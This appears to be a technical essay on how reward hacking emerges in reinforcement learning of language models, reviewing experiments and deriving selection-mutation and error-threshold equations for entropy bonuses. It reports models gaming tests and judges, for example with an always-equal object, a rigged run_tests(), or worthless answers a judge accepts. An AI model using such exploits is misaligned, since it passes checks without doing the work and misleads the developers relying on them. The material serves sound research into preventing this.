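One experiment tested whether some of the smaller models had seen too few hacks, using datasets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models tested hacked later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the hacking rate ended at about 80% with every dataset, so the share of hacks changed only the timing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate leveled off at about 19% with the 5% dataset and reached roughly 45% to 52% with the other two.

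Khalifa and colleagues attribute this effect to the share of hacks, since the dataset size was constant. But the number of hacks rose along with the share, from 100 to 400, so this comparison can't separate the two. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after about 190 hacks among the 15,599 examples in their larger dataset, but reached about 80% after 100 hacks among 2,000. This favors the share as the explanation, although the two experiments also differed in the total amount of training.

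The team also varied the sampling temperature for two models that had already learned to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had gone through the contaminated fine-tuning, hacked 96.3% of the time at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and 85.0% of the time at a temperature of 1. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, hacked 60.7% of the time at 0 and 60.0% at 1.

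In the larger model, randomness caused departures from the exploit, as mutation does once a type dominates a population. Some of those departures may have been failed hacks and not honest solutions. If the smaller model made a single choice with a 60% chance of hacking on every problem, it would hack on all of them at a temperature of 0. Its hacking rate didn't change with temperature, which suggests that whether it hacks depends largely on the problem. In a published example, it tries several combinations, fails to reach the target of 57 and changes the target to 175, a number it had reached. If failure triggers the hack, a higher temperature affects hacking mainly by changing how often the honest attempt succeeds.

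These are temperatures for testing finished models. They don't show what would have happened at a different temperature during training.

### How many rewarded exploits it takes

Sampling an exploit isn't enough if the grader rejects it. In genetics, the relevant supply is likewise the supply of beneficial mutations, not of all mutations. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a version of this for models whose only reward comes from another language model acting as a judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers to math problems, including a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each type of worthless answer, they calculated

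$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a,$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $p$ the probability that the starting model produces the answer, and $a$ the probability that the judge accepts it. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

Before fine-tuning, the model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these answers, and only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of 14 families of exploits. Lyu's team therefore raised $p$ by fine-tuning the model on data that contained each family at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. They rotated the doses across three versions of the model, so that a family could have a high dose in one run and a low dose in another while the judge stayed the same. They sampled at a temperature of 1, with 256 rollouts per step for 300 steps.

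An exploit took hold in 12 of the main runs, meaning that its share of test answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up. In all 12, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. The exploit that the judge accepted most often was first in only six, and the one the model produced most often was first in only two. The unseeded model never developed an exploit. Six further runs started from models with only two planted exploits, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors predicted different exploits to take hold first. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

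The timing also fits a supply limit. Across the 12 runs, the onset step was almost inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling exposure roughly halved the time to onset. The winning exploit had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by onset. For common keywords in the forest stories, however, doubling the base rate saved only a few steps. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times higher, which may account for part of the difference, because each rewarded sample probably moved the model further and a run left the supply-limited stage sooner.

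No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took hold in the main runs. This threshold probably reflects the 300-step length of the runs rather than a fixed minimum. An exploit that earns one reward per step would collect only about 300 in that time, near the lower end of what the successful exploits needed. The LeetCode exploit took hold after 80 to 100 steps, although it started at only 0.23 attempts per step, which would have produced about 20 attempts over that period if the rate hadn't risen. The number of rewards needed for takeover therefore depends on the training setup.

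Problem difficulty mattered here too. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the model. In seven pairs an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and in none did one take hold only on the easy problems. On hard problems the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses, so a rewarded response got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Some exploits with an exposure as high as 9.4 did not take hold on easy problems.

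Exposure predicted which exploit came first but not which one dominated at the end. In three of the six runs with two planted exploits, the second exploit, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced the first, even though it had started with less than 1.5 rewards per step. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. Only a behavior the judge accepts more often can then gain, and only if the model still samples it.

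### More rollouts, and a base rate that didn't predict onset

Deng and colleagues varied the other factor, the number of rollouts. Their 325 runs covered 33 training setups, two models, and two loopholes in the LeetCode environment. Most runs sampled the usual 16 rollouts per prompt, and some sampled 32 or 64. Takeover tended to begin earlier in runs with more rollouts per prompt.

Using more rollouts produces more hacks and also raises the advantage of a lone hack, from 3.75 in a group of 16 to 7.9 in a group of 64. When hacks are rare and the training code averages the update over all responses, going from 16 to 64 rollouts quadruples the number of hacks per step but only roughly doubles the average push toward hacking. A group of 64 is also more likely to contain an honest solution, which lowers the hack's advantage. Rollouts and hack probability are therefore not interchangeable, unlike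 population size and mutation rate in the formula $N\mu$.

In the same experiments, Deng's team compared different starting models and found that one with a higher initial hacking rate could take much longer to start hacking most of the time. They cite Prime Intellect's post for the expectation that a higher rate leads to an earlier onset. The two findings may not conflict, because they come from different comparisons.

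Prime Intellect changed the rewarded word but kept the model and task the same, so almost nothing except a word's base rate could affect its onset. Two starting models can differ in many other ways, especially in how often they solve problems honestly. In an invented example, one model hacks 0.2% of the time and produces four honest solutions in each group of 16, while another hacks 0.1% of the time and produces none. Under the GRPO formula, a hack from the first model gets an advantage of about 1.4, because the four honest solutions also pass, and a hack from the second gets 3.75. Multiplying the hack rate in percent by the advantage gives 0.29 for the first model and 0.38 for the second, so the second gets the stronger push toward hacking even though it hacks half as often. A higher base rate can therefore go with a later onset.

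The initial hacking rate also depends on how a hack is defined. Deng and colleagues count a response as a hack if it contains a harmful test function, even if the hack fails to earn the reward or the solution is correct anyway. Their rate can therefore include many attempts that selection doesn't favor over an honest answer. Exposure avoids this by counting only accepted exploits.

Reordering the same training problems also changed the onset. Deng's team used their simulator to choose four orderings that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. Putting easy problems first brought hacking forward, possibly because the hard problems then come together at the end, when few honest solutions are left to compete with hacks. Onset also varied by chance between runs with the same setup. When the team used the median onset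 of five real runs to predict the median of five more, the average error was 23.5%.

The other loophole let the model pass by satisfying only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, wrong solutions that happened to pass these tests were fairly common and solutions that hardcoded the example answers were much rarer, but the hardcoded solutions took over. One plausible reason is that hardcoding works on almost any problem, while an ordinary wrong solution passes only by luck and gives the model little it can reuse on other problems.

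A base rate is useful for ranking exploits within one training setup, as long as the grader accepts them about equally often, but it poorly predicts which of two setups will produce hacking first.

### Base rates too low to count

Predicting the onset of hacking from the supply of exploits requires knowing their base rate, but the most worrying exploits may be too rare to count. Measuring a one-in-a-million exploit directly would take millions of samples, though a large training run could still sample it many times.

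EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that lead toward an exploit, let the model continue, and record how often it hacks. They then give each hack an importance weight. If an opening is 10,000 times less likely under the model than under the source that supplied it, each resulting hack counts as one ten-thousandth.

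EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of coding exploits. It then measured how often the model used other exploits that were not in the examples. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that in an earlier attempt with reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Fine-tuning was cheaper and gave a smoother rise in exploits. The table compares the importance-sampling estimates with the rates the group measured by directly sampling many responses.

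| Training step | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

The method's estimates were too low by a factor of between several hundred and 100,000 for about the first 25 steps, and became roughly right only when exploits were common enough to count directly. Some later estimates exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the weights are. The first measured rate is also uncertain because it is based on two exploits.

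Importance sampling fails when the model reaches an exploit by a route that the chosen openings don't cover. EleutherAI found evidence of this when it searched the model's reasoning in successful hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At step 6, three of the four exploits contained no such words. The share without them was 62.5% of 56 exploits at step 15 and fell to 16.7% of 192 by step 44. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitable code, and the group describes them as looking "accidental".

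A rate estimated from deliberate hacking would therefore have missed most of the early exploits. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level, and correctly separated exploit types that later became common from those that didn't. That test was easy, though, because it mainly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on unrelated data.

Complicated exploits also appeared later. Four types, including one that requires reading the expected answer from the program's call stack, first appeared in the measurements at step 25. This fits the idea that exploits with several unlikely steps have a lower supply, although the group notes that the pattern isn't perfectly clean.

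### Is a model's sampling blind?

A geneticist could object to the whole comparison with mutation, because mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism. A language model can read the prompt, guess what the grader checks and write code for that purpose. If a model can aim at an exploit, calling its samples mutations would be misleading, and making them more random wouldn't be the main way to find exploits.

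The formula for supply uses a probability per rollout, and it works equally well whether that probability comes from careless mistakes or deliberate planning. But planning could change the probability during training, before the exploit has earned much reward, and a base rate measured at the start would then be outdated.

EleutherAI's keyword search suggests that models at first sample exploits mostly without planning them. However, the search can miss plans that use none of the listed words, and the prompts contained hints about how each exploit worked. The training method also matters, because supervised fine-tuning shows the model finished exploits, while in reinforcement learning the model has to produce them itself.

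In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied the same question in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three loopholes, one of which lets the model define an object that counts as equal to anything. At regular points in training, they showed the model the same problems and solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models scored the answers.

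The model could judge correctness by about step 27, predict the tests by about step 47, and explain exploits by about step 103. The share of hacks in its responses reached a lasting 25% only at about step 164. By this measure, the model understood the exploits about 60 steps before hacking became common.

Even so, the first hack may have come before understanding. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model already uses the always-equal object at step 40 and describes it as a correct solution. By step 140, it writes in its reasoning that the object doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests. The researchers also gave the model the same set of hacked solutions at each stage. It treated 82% of them as correct at step 40 and 14% at step 200, while the share it recognized as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. These figures measure what the model recognizes, not what it intended when it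 wrote a hack. Still, the order fits EleutherAI's result. The first exploits look like mistakes, selection rewards them, and the model understands them later.

Other results from the same experiments are harder to explain with a fixed mutation rate. Beigi's team compared points in training before the hacking rate rose sharply. When the model hacked less than 5% of the time but did well on the questions about exploits, its hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 37%. When it already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but did poorly on the questions, the rate 20 steps later was 25%. The current hacking rate, which the supply formula uses, was therefore not enough to predict the later rate.

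They also changed the reward halfway through. When they closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the remaining one and reached between 49% and 61% within 60 steps. Ordinary selection could produce this apparent change of aim if the samples already contained all three exploits and only one still earned reward. When they switched to an accurate reward, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain exploits. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Part of this speed may come from the remaining 3%, which is far higher than the rate at which a new exploit usually starts. The rest may come from knowledge that the accurate reward never removed.

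The evidence suggests the comparison with blind mutation works best early in a run and for simple exploits. The worthless answers that Lyu's team planted need no reasoning, which may be one reason a base rate measured before training predicted the first winner so well. Even with these answers, the winners in the main runs collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting exposure, because reinforcement raised the rate during training.

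The objection also matters for temperature. An accidental exploit depends on a series of small, uncertain choices, which a change in temperature can make more or less likely. Once a model has learned to reason toward an exploit, it may make the important choice early and with high confidence, so a modest change in temperature should have less effect. If so, rollout temperature would most affect the supply of exploits before the model learns to do this, when most runs show almost no hacking.

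## The entropy bonus as a mutation term in the learning equation

Unlike rollout temperature, an entropy bonus acts on the model directly in every update, even when the batch contains no exploit. A single differential equation describes how reward and the bonus together change the mix of strategies. One part of it is the selection equation from evolutionary biology, and several authors call the rest mutation. If the analogy holds, a larger bonus coefficient $\lambda$ should act like a higher mutation rate and, among other things, supply strategies that the model rarely uses.

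### Deriving the equation

Suppose a model answers a prompt with one of $n$ strategies. Strategy $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the rollouts and earns an average reward $r_i$. With an entropy bonus on strategies, the training objective is

$$F = \sum_i x_i r_i - \lambda \sum_i x_i \ln x_i,$$

the expected reward $\bar r$ plus $\lambda$ times the strategy-level entropy.

Gradient ascent takes small steps in the direction that raises $F$ fastest, and that direction depends on how one measures the size of a step. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the change in the model's parameters. Natural-gradient ascent measures the change in the probabilities themselves, which gives a simpler equation. For shares that sum to one, the natural-gradient rule is

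$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big(g_i - \sum_j x_j g_j\Big), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the rate at which $F$ rises as strategy $i$ gains probability, and a strategy grows if its $g_i$ is above average. Differentiating $F$ gives $g_i = r_i - \lambda \ln x_i - \lambda$. The last $\lambda$ is the same for every strategy, so it cancels, leaving

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big[(r_i - \bar r) - \lambda\Big(\ln x_i - \sum_j x_j \ln x_j\Big)\Big].$$

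The reward part is the replicator equation, the continuous-time version of the selection rule from genetics. The entropy part raises the shares of strategies whose $-\ln x_i$, which is large for rare strategies, is above the average over all strategies, and lowers the others. On its own, it would make all the shares equal.

### Two strategies

With one exploit and one honest strategy, the equation has an exact solution. Let $x$ be the exploit's share, $z = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ its log-odds, and $D$ the exploit's average reward minus the honest strategy's. The log-odds change at the difference between the two growth rates, so the averages cancel and

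$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \lambda z.$$

Starting from $z_0$, the solution is

$$z(t) = \frac{D}{\lambda} + \Big(z_0 - \frac{D}{\lambda}\Big)e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The entropy bonus makes $z$ settle at $D/\lambda$, where selection and the pull toward equal shares cancel. Without the bonus, $z$ would rise by $D$ per unit of time forever.

| D/λ | Exploit's share at rest | Honest share at rest |
|---|---|---|
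| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The base rate appears only in $z_0$, whose influence fades by a factor of $e$ every $1/\lambda$ units of time. The bonus therefore makes a rare exploit more common even if the exploit brings no extra reward. With $D = 0$, an exploit that starts at a rate of 1 in 10,000 reaches 3.3% after a time of $1/\lambda$ and keeps rising toward 50%. On a LeetCode problem that the model always solves, a rigged `run_tests()` gets no more reward than an honest answer, yet a strategy-level bonus would still raise the rate of hacking.

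GRPO also penalizes the model for departing from a reference copy, which has the opposite effect on a rare exploit. If the penalty has coefficient $\beta$ and the reference copy's log-odds of using the exploit are $z_{\text{ref}}$, the equation becomes $dz/dt = D - \beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})$. The penalty pulls the exploit back to its base rate, while the entropy bonus pulls it toward 50%.

The resting point depends only on the ratio $D/\lambda$, so doubling every reward shifts it exactly as halving $\lambda$ does. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) uses this equivalence in a model of technology adoption, where a tax on all earnings makes people choose more randomly.

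GRPO changes the calculation because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation but does not rescale the entropy bonus. On a prompt where every hack passes and every honest attempt fails, the effective $D$, averaged over random groups of 16, is about 1.9 when half the rollouts hack and rises to 3.75 when either strategy is rare. These values don't depend on how many points the grader gives. For honest attempts to keep 1% of the rollouts, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.8. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the resting log-odds of hacking would be 375, and the honest share would be practically zero.

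### Where the equation came from

Researchers first derived this equation for Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a running estimate $Q_i$ of the reward from each action. In the Boltzmann version, the agent chooses actions with a softmax over these estimates at temperature $T$. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, give the derivation in full, and for two actions it takes two lines. Each estimate moves toward the latest reward at a learning rate $\alpha$, so $dQ_i/dt = \alpha(r_i - Q_i)$. The log-odds are $z = (Q_1 - Q_2)/T$, and therefore

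$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{T}D - \alpha z.$$

Measuring time in units of $T/\alpha$ turns this into $dz/dt = D - Tz$, so the temperature takes the place of $\lambda$. Kianercy and Galstyan also show that the learner minimizes $-F$ with $T$ in place of $\lambda$, a quantity resembling the free energy of physics. An agent with no entropy bonus therefore maximizes the same objective as one with a bonus.

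Before the change of time units, however, a higher temperature weakens selection, because $D$ is divided by $T$, but leaves the decay rate $\alpha$ unchanged. The decay comes from the agent gradually replacing old rewards with new ones. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, whose model sets memory decay separately from the sensitivity of choices to past rewards, attribute the entropy term to memory decay. With perfect memory the term vanishes and only selection remains, even though the agents still choose at random. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) also treats the coefficient as memory loss.

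Ordinary policy-gradient training of language models has no such decay. Its updates add to the logits, and the effect of an old reward doesn't fade. An entropy bonus creates the $-\lambda z$ term, but a higher rollout temperature doesn't, although the same symbol $T$ appears in both softmax formulas. With an entropy bonus and step size $\eta$, one natural-gradient update multiplies the log-odds by $1 - \eta\lambda$ and then adds $\eta D$. A temperature above one also multiplies log-odds by a constant below one, so the bonus in effect raises the temperature slightly at every step, and the change is stored in the model's parameters. If $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, 200 steps have the same effect on a choice with no reward gap as a temperature of 1.22.

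The word "mutation" comes from *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003). *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes the model as identifying the reward term with exploitation and selection, and the entropy term with exploration and mutation. The model assumes a constant temperature and simultaneous updates to all actions. Real Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action taken, so estimates for rarely chosen actions change more slowly than the model predicts.

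A later variant, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, corrects for this by dividing each update by the probability of the action taken. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that, in the limit of small steps, the equation is exact for frequency-adjusted Q-learning at a constant temperature and only approximate for ordinary Q-learning.

Most of this work concerns several agents learning at once, where each agent's rewards depend on what the others do. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove that learners in a broad class of competitive games converge to a single resting mix as long as they all keep exploring. Sato and Crutchfield's agents, which played rock-paper-scissors with memory decay, could instead cycle or behave chaotically. The learning dynamics are simpler for a single model with fixed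 rewards because $F$ has only one peak.

The learning equation can have more than one resting point if $D$ depends on the exploit's share. For example, a model may at first write a complicated hack so badly that the hack earns less than an honest attempt, but write it well once it hacks often. Then $D$ is negative when the exploit is rare and positive when it is common. At low $\lambda$ the model can settle near either zero hacking or total hacking.

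Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, analyze games with this structure. In their example, one player starts with a 5% chance of using its first strategy. Raising that player's temperature until only one resting point remains, then lowering it again, leaves the player with a 99.7% chance of using that strategy. By analogy, a temporary increase in $\lambda$ could start an exploit that persists after $\lambda$ returns to its old value. This prediction comes from a two-strategy model, and it assumes that hacks improve with practice, which may not hold for simple exploits.

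### Is it mutation?

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta call the entropy term mutation because it increases the variety of the population, and Garrido-Merchán writes that it acts as mutation. Galstyan (2009) disagrees, writing in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* that the term "does not have a direct analogue in population biology", but elsewhere in the same paper he calls it the entropy (mutation) term.

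The standard biological equation offers a test. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) introduces mutation as a chance that an offspring doesn't use its parent's strategy. The resulting replicator-mutator equation, in the notation of *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022), is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j x_j f_j q_{ji} - x_i \phi.$$

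Here $f_j$ is the fitness of type $j$, $q_{ji}$ is the probability that its offspring are of type $i$, and $\phi$ is the average fitness. The sum includes offspring of every other type, so type $i$ gains members even when it has none.

Suppose there are two types, and the honest type has fitness 1 and mutates into the exploit with probability $\mu$. Mutation then adds $\mu(1-x)$ per unit of time to the exploit's share $x$. The entropy term adds $\lambda x(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{x}$, which is about $\lambda x \ln(1/x)$ when $x$ is small. The table uses $\mu = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

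| Exploit's share | Gain from mutation | Gain from the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0009 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.0000014 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

Mutation adds to the exploit's share at a nearly constant rate, however rare the exploit is. The entropy term multiplies the existing share, so its contribution shrinks almost in proportion to that share. When the share is exactly zero, the entropy term adds nothing, and Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove point out that a strategy with an initial share of zero remains at zero.

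For a language model, this last difference matters mainly when top-p discards tokens. If the code computes the entropy from the model's full distribution, the bonus still raises a discarded token's logit and may eventually lift the token above the cutoff. If it computes the entropy after the cutoff, the bonus doesn't raise that logit.

The two equations also differ in how much of the losing strategy survives. Suppose the exploit has fitness 2 and the honest strategy 1. Mutation at a rate of 0.001 keeps the honest share at about 0.2%, and doubling the rate doubles that share. With an entropy bonus and $D = 1$, the honest share is about $e^{-1/\lambda}$. Doubling $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it from 0.005% to 0.7%, a factor of almost 150. A developer who treated the bonus as a mutation rate would misjudge the effect of a small change in either direction.

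The equations have important features in common. Both reduce to pure selection when their coefficient is zero, and both prevent any strategy from disappearing completely. Standard models of replication with mutation also have one stable equilibrium when fitness is fixed and mutation can eventually connect every type to every other. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* states this for the two best-known, the Eigen and Crow-Kimura models.<br>

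The same 2026 text describes a sharp transition in those models at a critical mutation rate. The two-strategy entropy equation has no such transition, because its resting shares vary smoothly with $\lambda$.

The entropy term has a fairly close biological relative in negative frequency-dependent selection, where a type's advantage grows as it becomes rarer, but not in mutation. Because the term multiplies $x_i$, we can include it in fitness by giving each strategy an effective reward of $r_i + \lambda \ln(1/x_i)$, which adds more reward for rarer strategies. Similarly, a prey animal with an unusual color may benefit if predators search for the common color. Galstyan's claim is therefore right about mutation but somewhat too strong about biology as a whole.

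Garrido-Merchán's glossary pairs the replicator-mutator equation with a softmax update plus entropy. He says two models correspond exactly only if a map between them preserves their solutions. By that rule the pairing is an analogy, because the two equations settle at different shares of each behavior. For reward hacking, the analogy works best once an exploit is common, when the entropy bonus preserves some honest rollouts, and worst before the exploit is established, when a constant supply of new mutants would matter most.

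### What ordinary gradients change

Language-model training doesn't normally use the natural gradient. Under ordinary gradient ascent on two logits, both logits move by an amount proportional to $x(1-x)$, in opposite directions, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2x(1-x)(D - \lambda z).$$

The resting point is still $D/\lambda$, but the factor $2x(1-x)$ slows the approach to it when either strategy is rare. When the exploit has probability 1 in 10,000, the factor is about 0.0002. It is this small because slightly changing the logit of a very unlikely option barely changes the expected reward or the entropy, so both gradients are tiny.

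Under the ordinary gradient, the bonus alone therefore does almost nothing to make a very rare exploit more common. With $D = 0$, the natural gradient takes a time of $1/\lambda$ to raise an exploit from 1 in 10,000 to 3.3%, and the ordinary gradient takes about 600 times as long. The bonus mostly adds randomness to choices that are already uncertain and has little effect on those that are nearly settled.

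The bonus is as strong relative to the reward as before, because the same factor multiplies both terms. At an exploit rate of 1 in 10,000, it nearly doubles the initial rate of growth under either gradient when $\lambda = 0.1D$, and adds 9% when $\lambda = 0.01D$. But the reward term acts only in batches that contain an exploit, which is about one step in 39 with 256 rollouts per step. In the other steps, only the bonus raises the exploit's logit. Under the ordinary gradient its effect is close to zero, so the wait for the first exploit still depends mostly on the base rate and the rollout temperature.

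Ordinary Q-learning slows down for rare actions in a similar way, and frequency adjustment corrects this. But an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 then gets an update 10,000 times as large when it occurs. Such large updates cause the same kind of instability as importance weights on rare tokens.

The natural and ordinary gradients predict different delays before a rare exploit takes over, and the experiments with planted exploits provide a rough test. Without a bonus, the predicted delay is proportional to the exploit's initial log-odds under the natural gradient and roughly proportional to $1/x_0$ under the ordinary gradient, where $x_0$ is the base rate. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, "copper" took about four times as long to take over as "forgotten", which was 25 times as common at the start. The natural gradient predicts a factor of 2.3 and the ordinary gradient a factor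 of 20.

For Lyu and colleagues' planted answers, onset was almost inversely proportional to exposure, which fits the ordinary gradient better. The equation also explains why exposure is a good predictor, since a rare exploit's initial push is about $2xD$, and $D$ is close to the judge's acceptance rate when other answers seldom pass. Real training probably lies between the two equations, partly because common optimizers such as Adam enlarge small gradients.

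### A bonus on tokens

So far the bonus has applied to entropy over strategies, but training code has no list of strategies and usually applies the bonus to token-level entropy. This makes little difference if an exploit depends on a single choice between two tokens, because the token's log-odds are then the strategy's log-odds. The same equation applies as long as the code averages both the reward term and the bonus over tokens.

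A token-level bonus affects an exploit differently when the exploit needs several choices. Suppose one exploit needs a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another needs two choices of 1% each. A bonus on strategies has the same effect on both, because they have the same base rate. Under the ordinary gradient, a token-level bonus raises the log-odds of the single token by $0.0018\lambda$ per unit of time and those of the first of the two 1% choices by $0.091\lambda$, about 50 times as much.

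The reward is also weak at that first choice, because only 1% of the rollouts that take it complete the exploit. The reward gap there is $0.01D$, so at $\lambda = 0.01D$ the bonus pushes 4.6 times as hard as the reward. A token-level bonus can therefore make the first step toward an exploit more common before training has reinforced the exploit. It does the same for every other 1% choice, including those that don't lead to an exploit. The bonus acts on the second choice only in the 1% of rollouts that reach that choice.

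An exploit that takes thirteen 50/50 choices is at the other extreme. An entropy bonus on strategies would make it more likely, because its base rate is low. Neither a token-level bonus nor rollout temperature affects it, because each choice already has maximum entropy.

How $\lambda$ is set can matter as much as where the bonus applies. At a fixed $\lambda$, varied names and comments elsewhere in a response don't weaken the bonus's push at the fork, because each position contributes its own gradient. If the code instead adjusts $\lambda$ to hold average token entropy at a target, varied wording alone can meet the target. $\lambda$ then falls, and an exploit can take over at the fork while the logged entropy stays level.

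The usual token-level bonus also omits a choice's effect on the entropy of later tokens, which a bonus on the entropy of the whole response would include. The whole-response entropy equals the strategy-level entropy plus the average entropy of the text within each strategy. If the exploit's text has $\Delta h$ more nats of entropy than the honest strategy's, the resting point under this bonus moves from $D/\lambda$ to $D/\lambda + \Delta h$, so a strategy with more varied wording gains share even when it earns no more reward.

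## The error threshold and when randomness defeats selection

With only two strategies, raising the entropy coefficient $\lambda$ gradually lowers the exploit's resting share. But an exploit usually competes with an enormous number of other texts, and then the drop can be abrupt. The exploit makes up most of the rollouts until randomness reaches a certain level, and slightly above that level it nearly disappears. This resembles the error threshold in genetics, which comes from a model of molecules that copy themselves with errors.

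### Eigen's model

Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, treats each molecule as a sequence of $L$ letters. Copying gets each letter wrong with probability $u$, so a whole copy is free of errors with probability

$$Q = (1-u)^L.$$

This fidelity has the same form as the chance that a model finishes a response without a ruinous mistake. One sequence, the master, makes $s$ copies in the time that each of the others makes one.

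Let $x$ be the master's share of the population. In one round the master produces $sx$ copies, of which a fraction $Q$ are accurate, and the other sequences produce $1-x$ copies. If copying errors never recreate the master, its new share is $sQx/(sx + 1 - x)$. The share stops changing when $sx + 1 - x = sQ$, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{sQ-1}{s-1}.$$

This is Eigen's published result in simpler notation. The master survives only if $sQ > 1$, and for small $u$ that condition is approximately

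$$u < \frac{\ln s}{L}.$$

For a sequence of 300 letters, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.23% per letter when $s = 2$ and about 0.77% when $s = 10$.

| Error rate per letter | Master's share, s = 2 | Master's share, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 72% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 48% | 71% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.25% | 0 | 41% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 14% |
| 0.7% | 0 | 2.4% |
| 0.8% | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the master's copying speed from $s = 2$ to $s = 10$ raises the tolerable error rate by a factor of only 3.3, because the tolerable rate depends on the logarithm of $s$. Length matters much more, since doubling it halves the tolerable error rate. For a given copying accuracy, selection can therefore preserve sequences only up to a certain length. At an error rate of 0.1% and $s = 2$, the limit is about 690 letters.

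The master sequence disappears while copying is still very accurate. At the threshold for $s = 2$, a copy contains 0.7 errors on average, and half of all copies are perfect. *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology* describes a uniform distribution over all sequences, which arises when copying inserts right and wrong letters equally often. With a two-letter alphabet, this requires an error rate of 50%, about 200 times the threshold.

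The table shows the master declining steadily to zero, although biologists often call its loss a "catastrophe", which suggests a sudden collapse. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, compare this loss to walking from mountains down to a plain. Just below the threshold, the master is rare and most of the population consists of its mutants. Eigen and Peter Schuster later named such a group of related sequences a quasispecies.

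Bull and colleagues explain the threshold with replacement rates. A type's replacement rate is its number of offspring times the fraction that keep the parent's type. The master's rate is $sQ$, while the rest of the population has a rate of 1 because its mutants still belong to the rest. The two rates are equal at the threshold, so selection continues above it but favors the other sequences. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) make this the main conclusion of *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, and reject the common description of the threshold as the point where mutation overpowers selection.

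### A critical entropy coefficient

Eigen's formulas are published results. The formulas below for a language model's policy are derived from the learning equation with an entropy bonus, and the numbers are calculated from those formulas, not measured.

At rest, the learning equation requires $r_i - \lambda \ln x_i$ to be the same for every strategy $i$ that the policy uses. The resting shares are therefore proportional to $e^{r_i/\lambda}$. Suppose there are $M$ possible texts. One of them is an exploit with reward 1, and the other $M-1$ earn nothing. The exploit's share is

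$$x_E = \frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda} + M - 1}.$$

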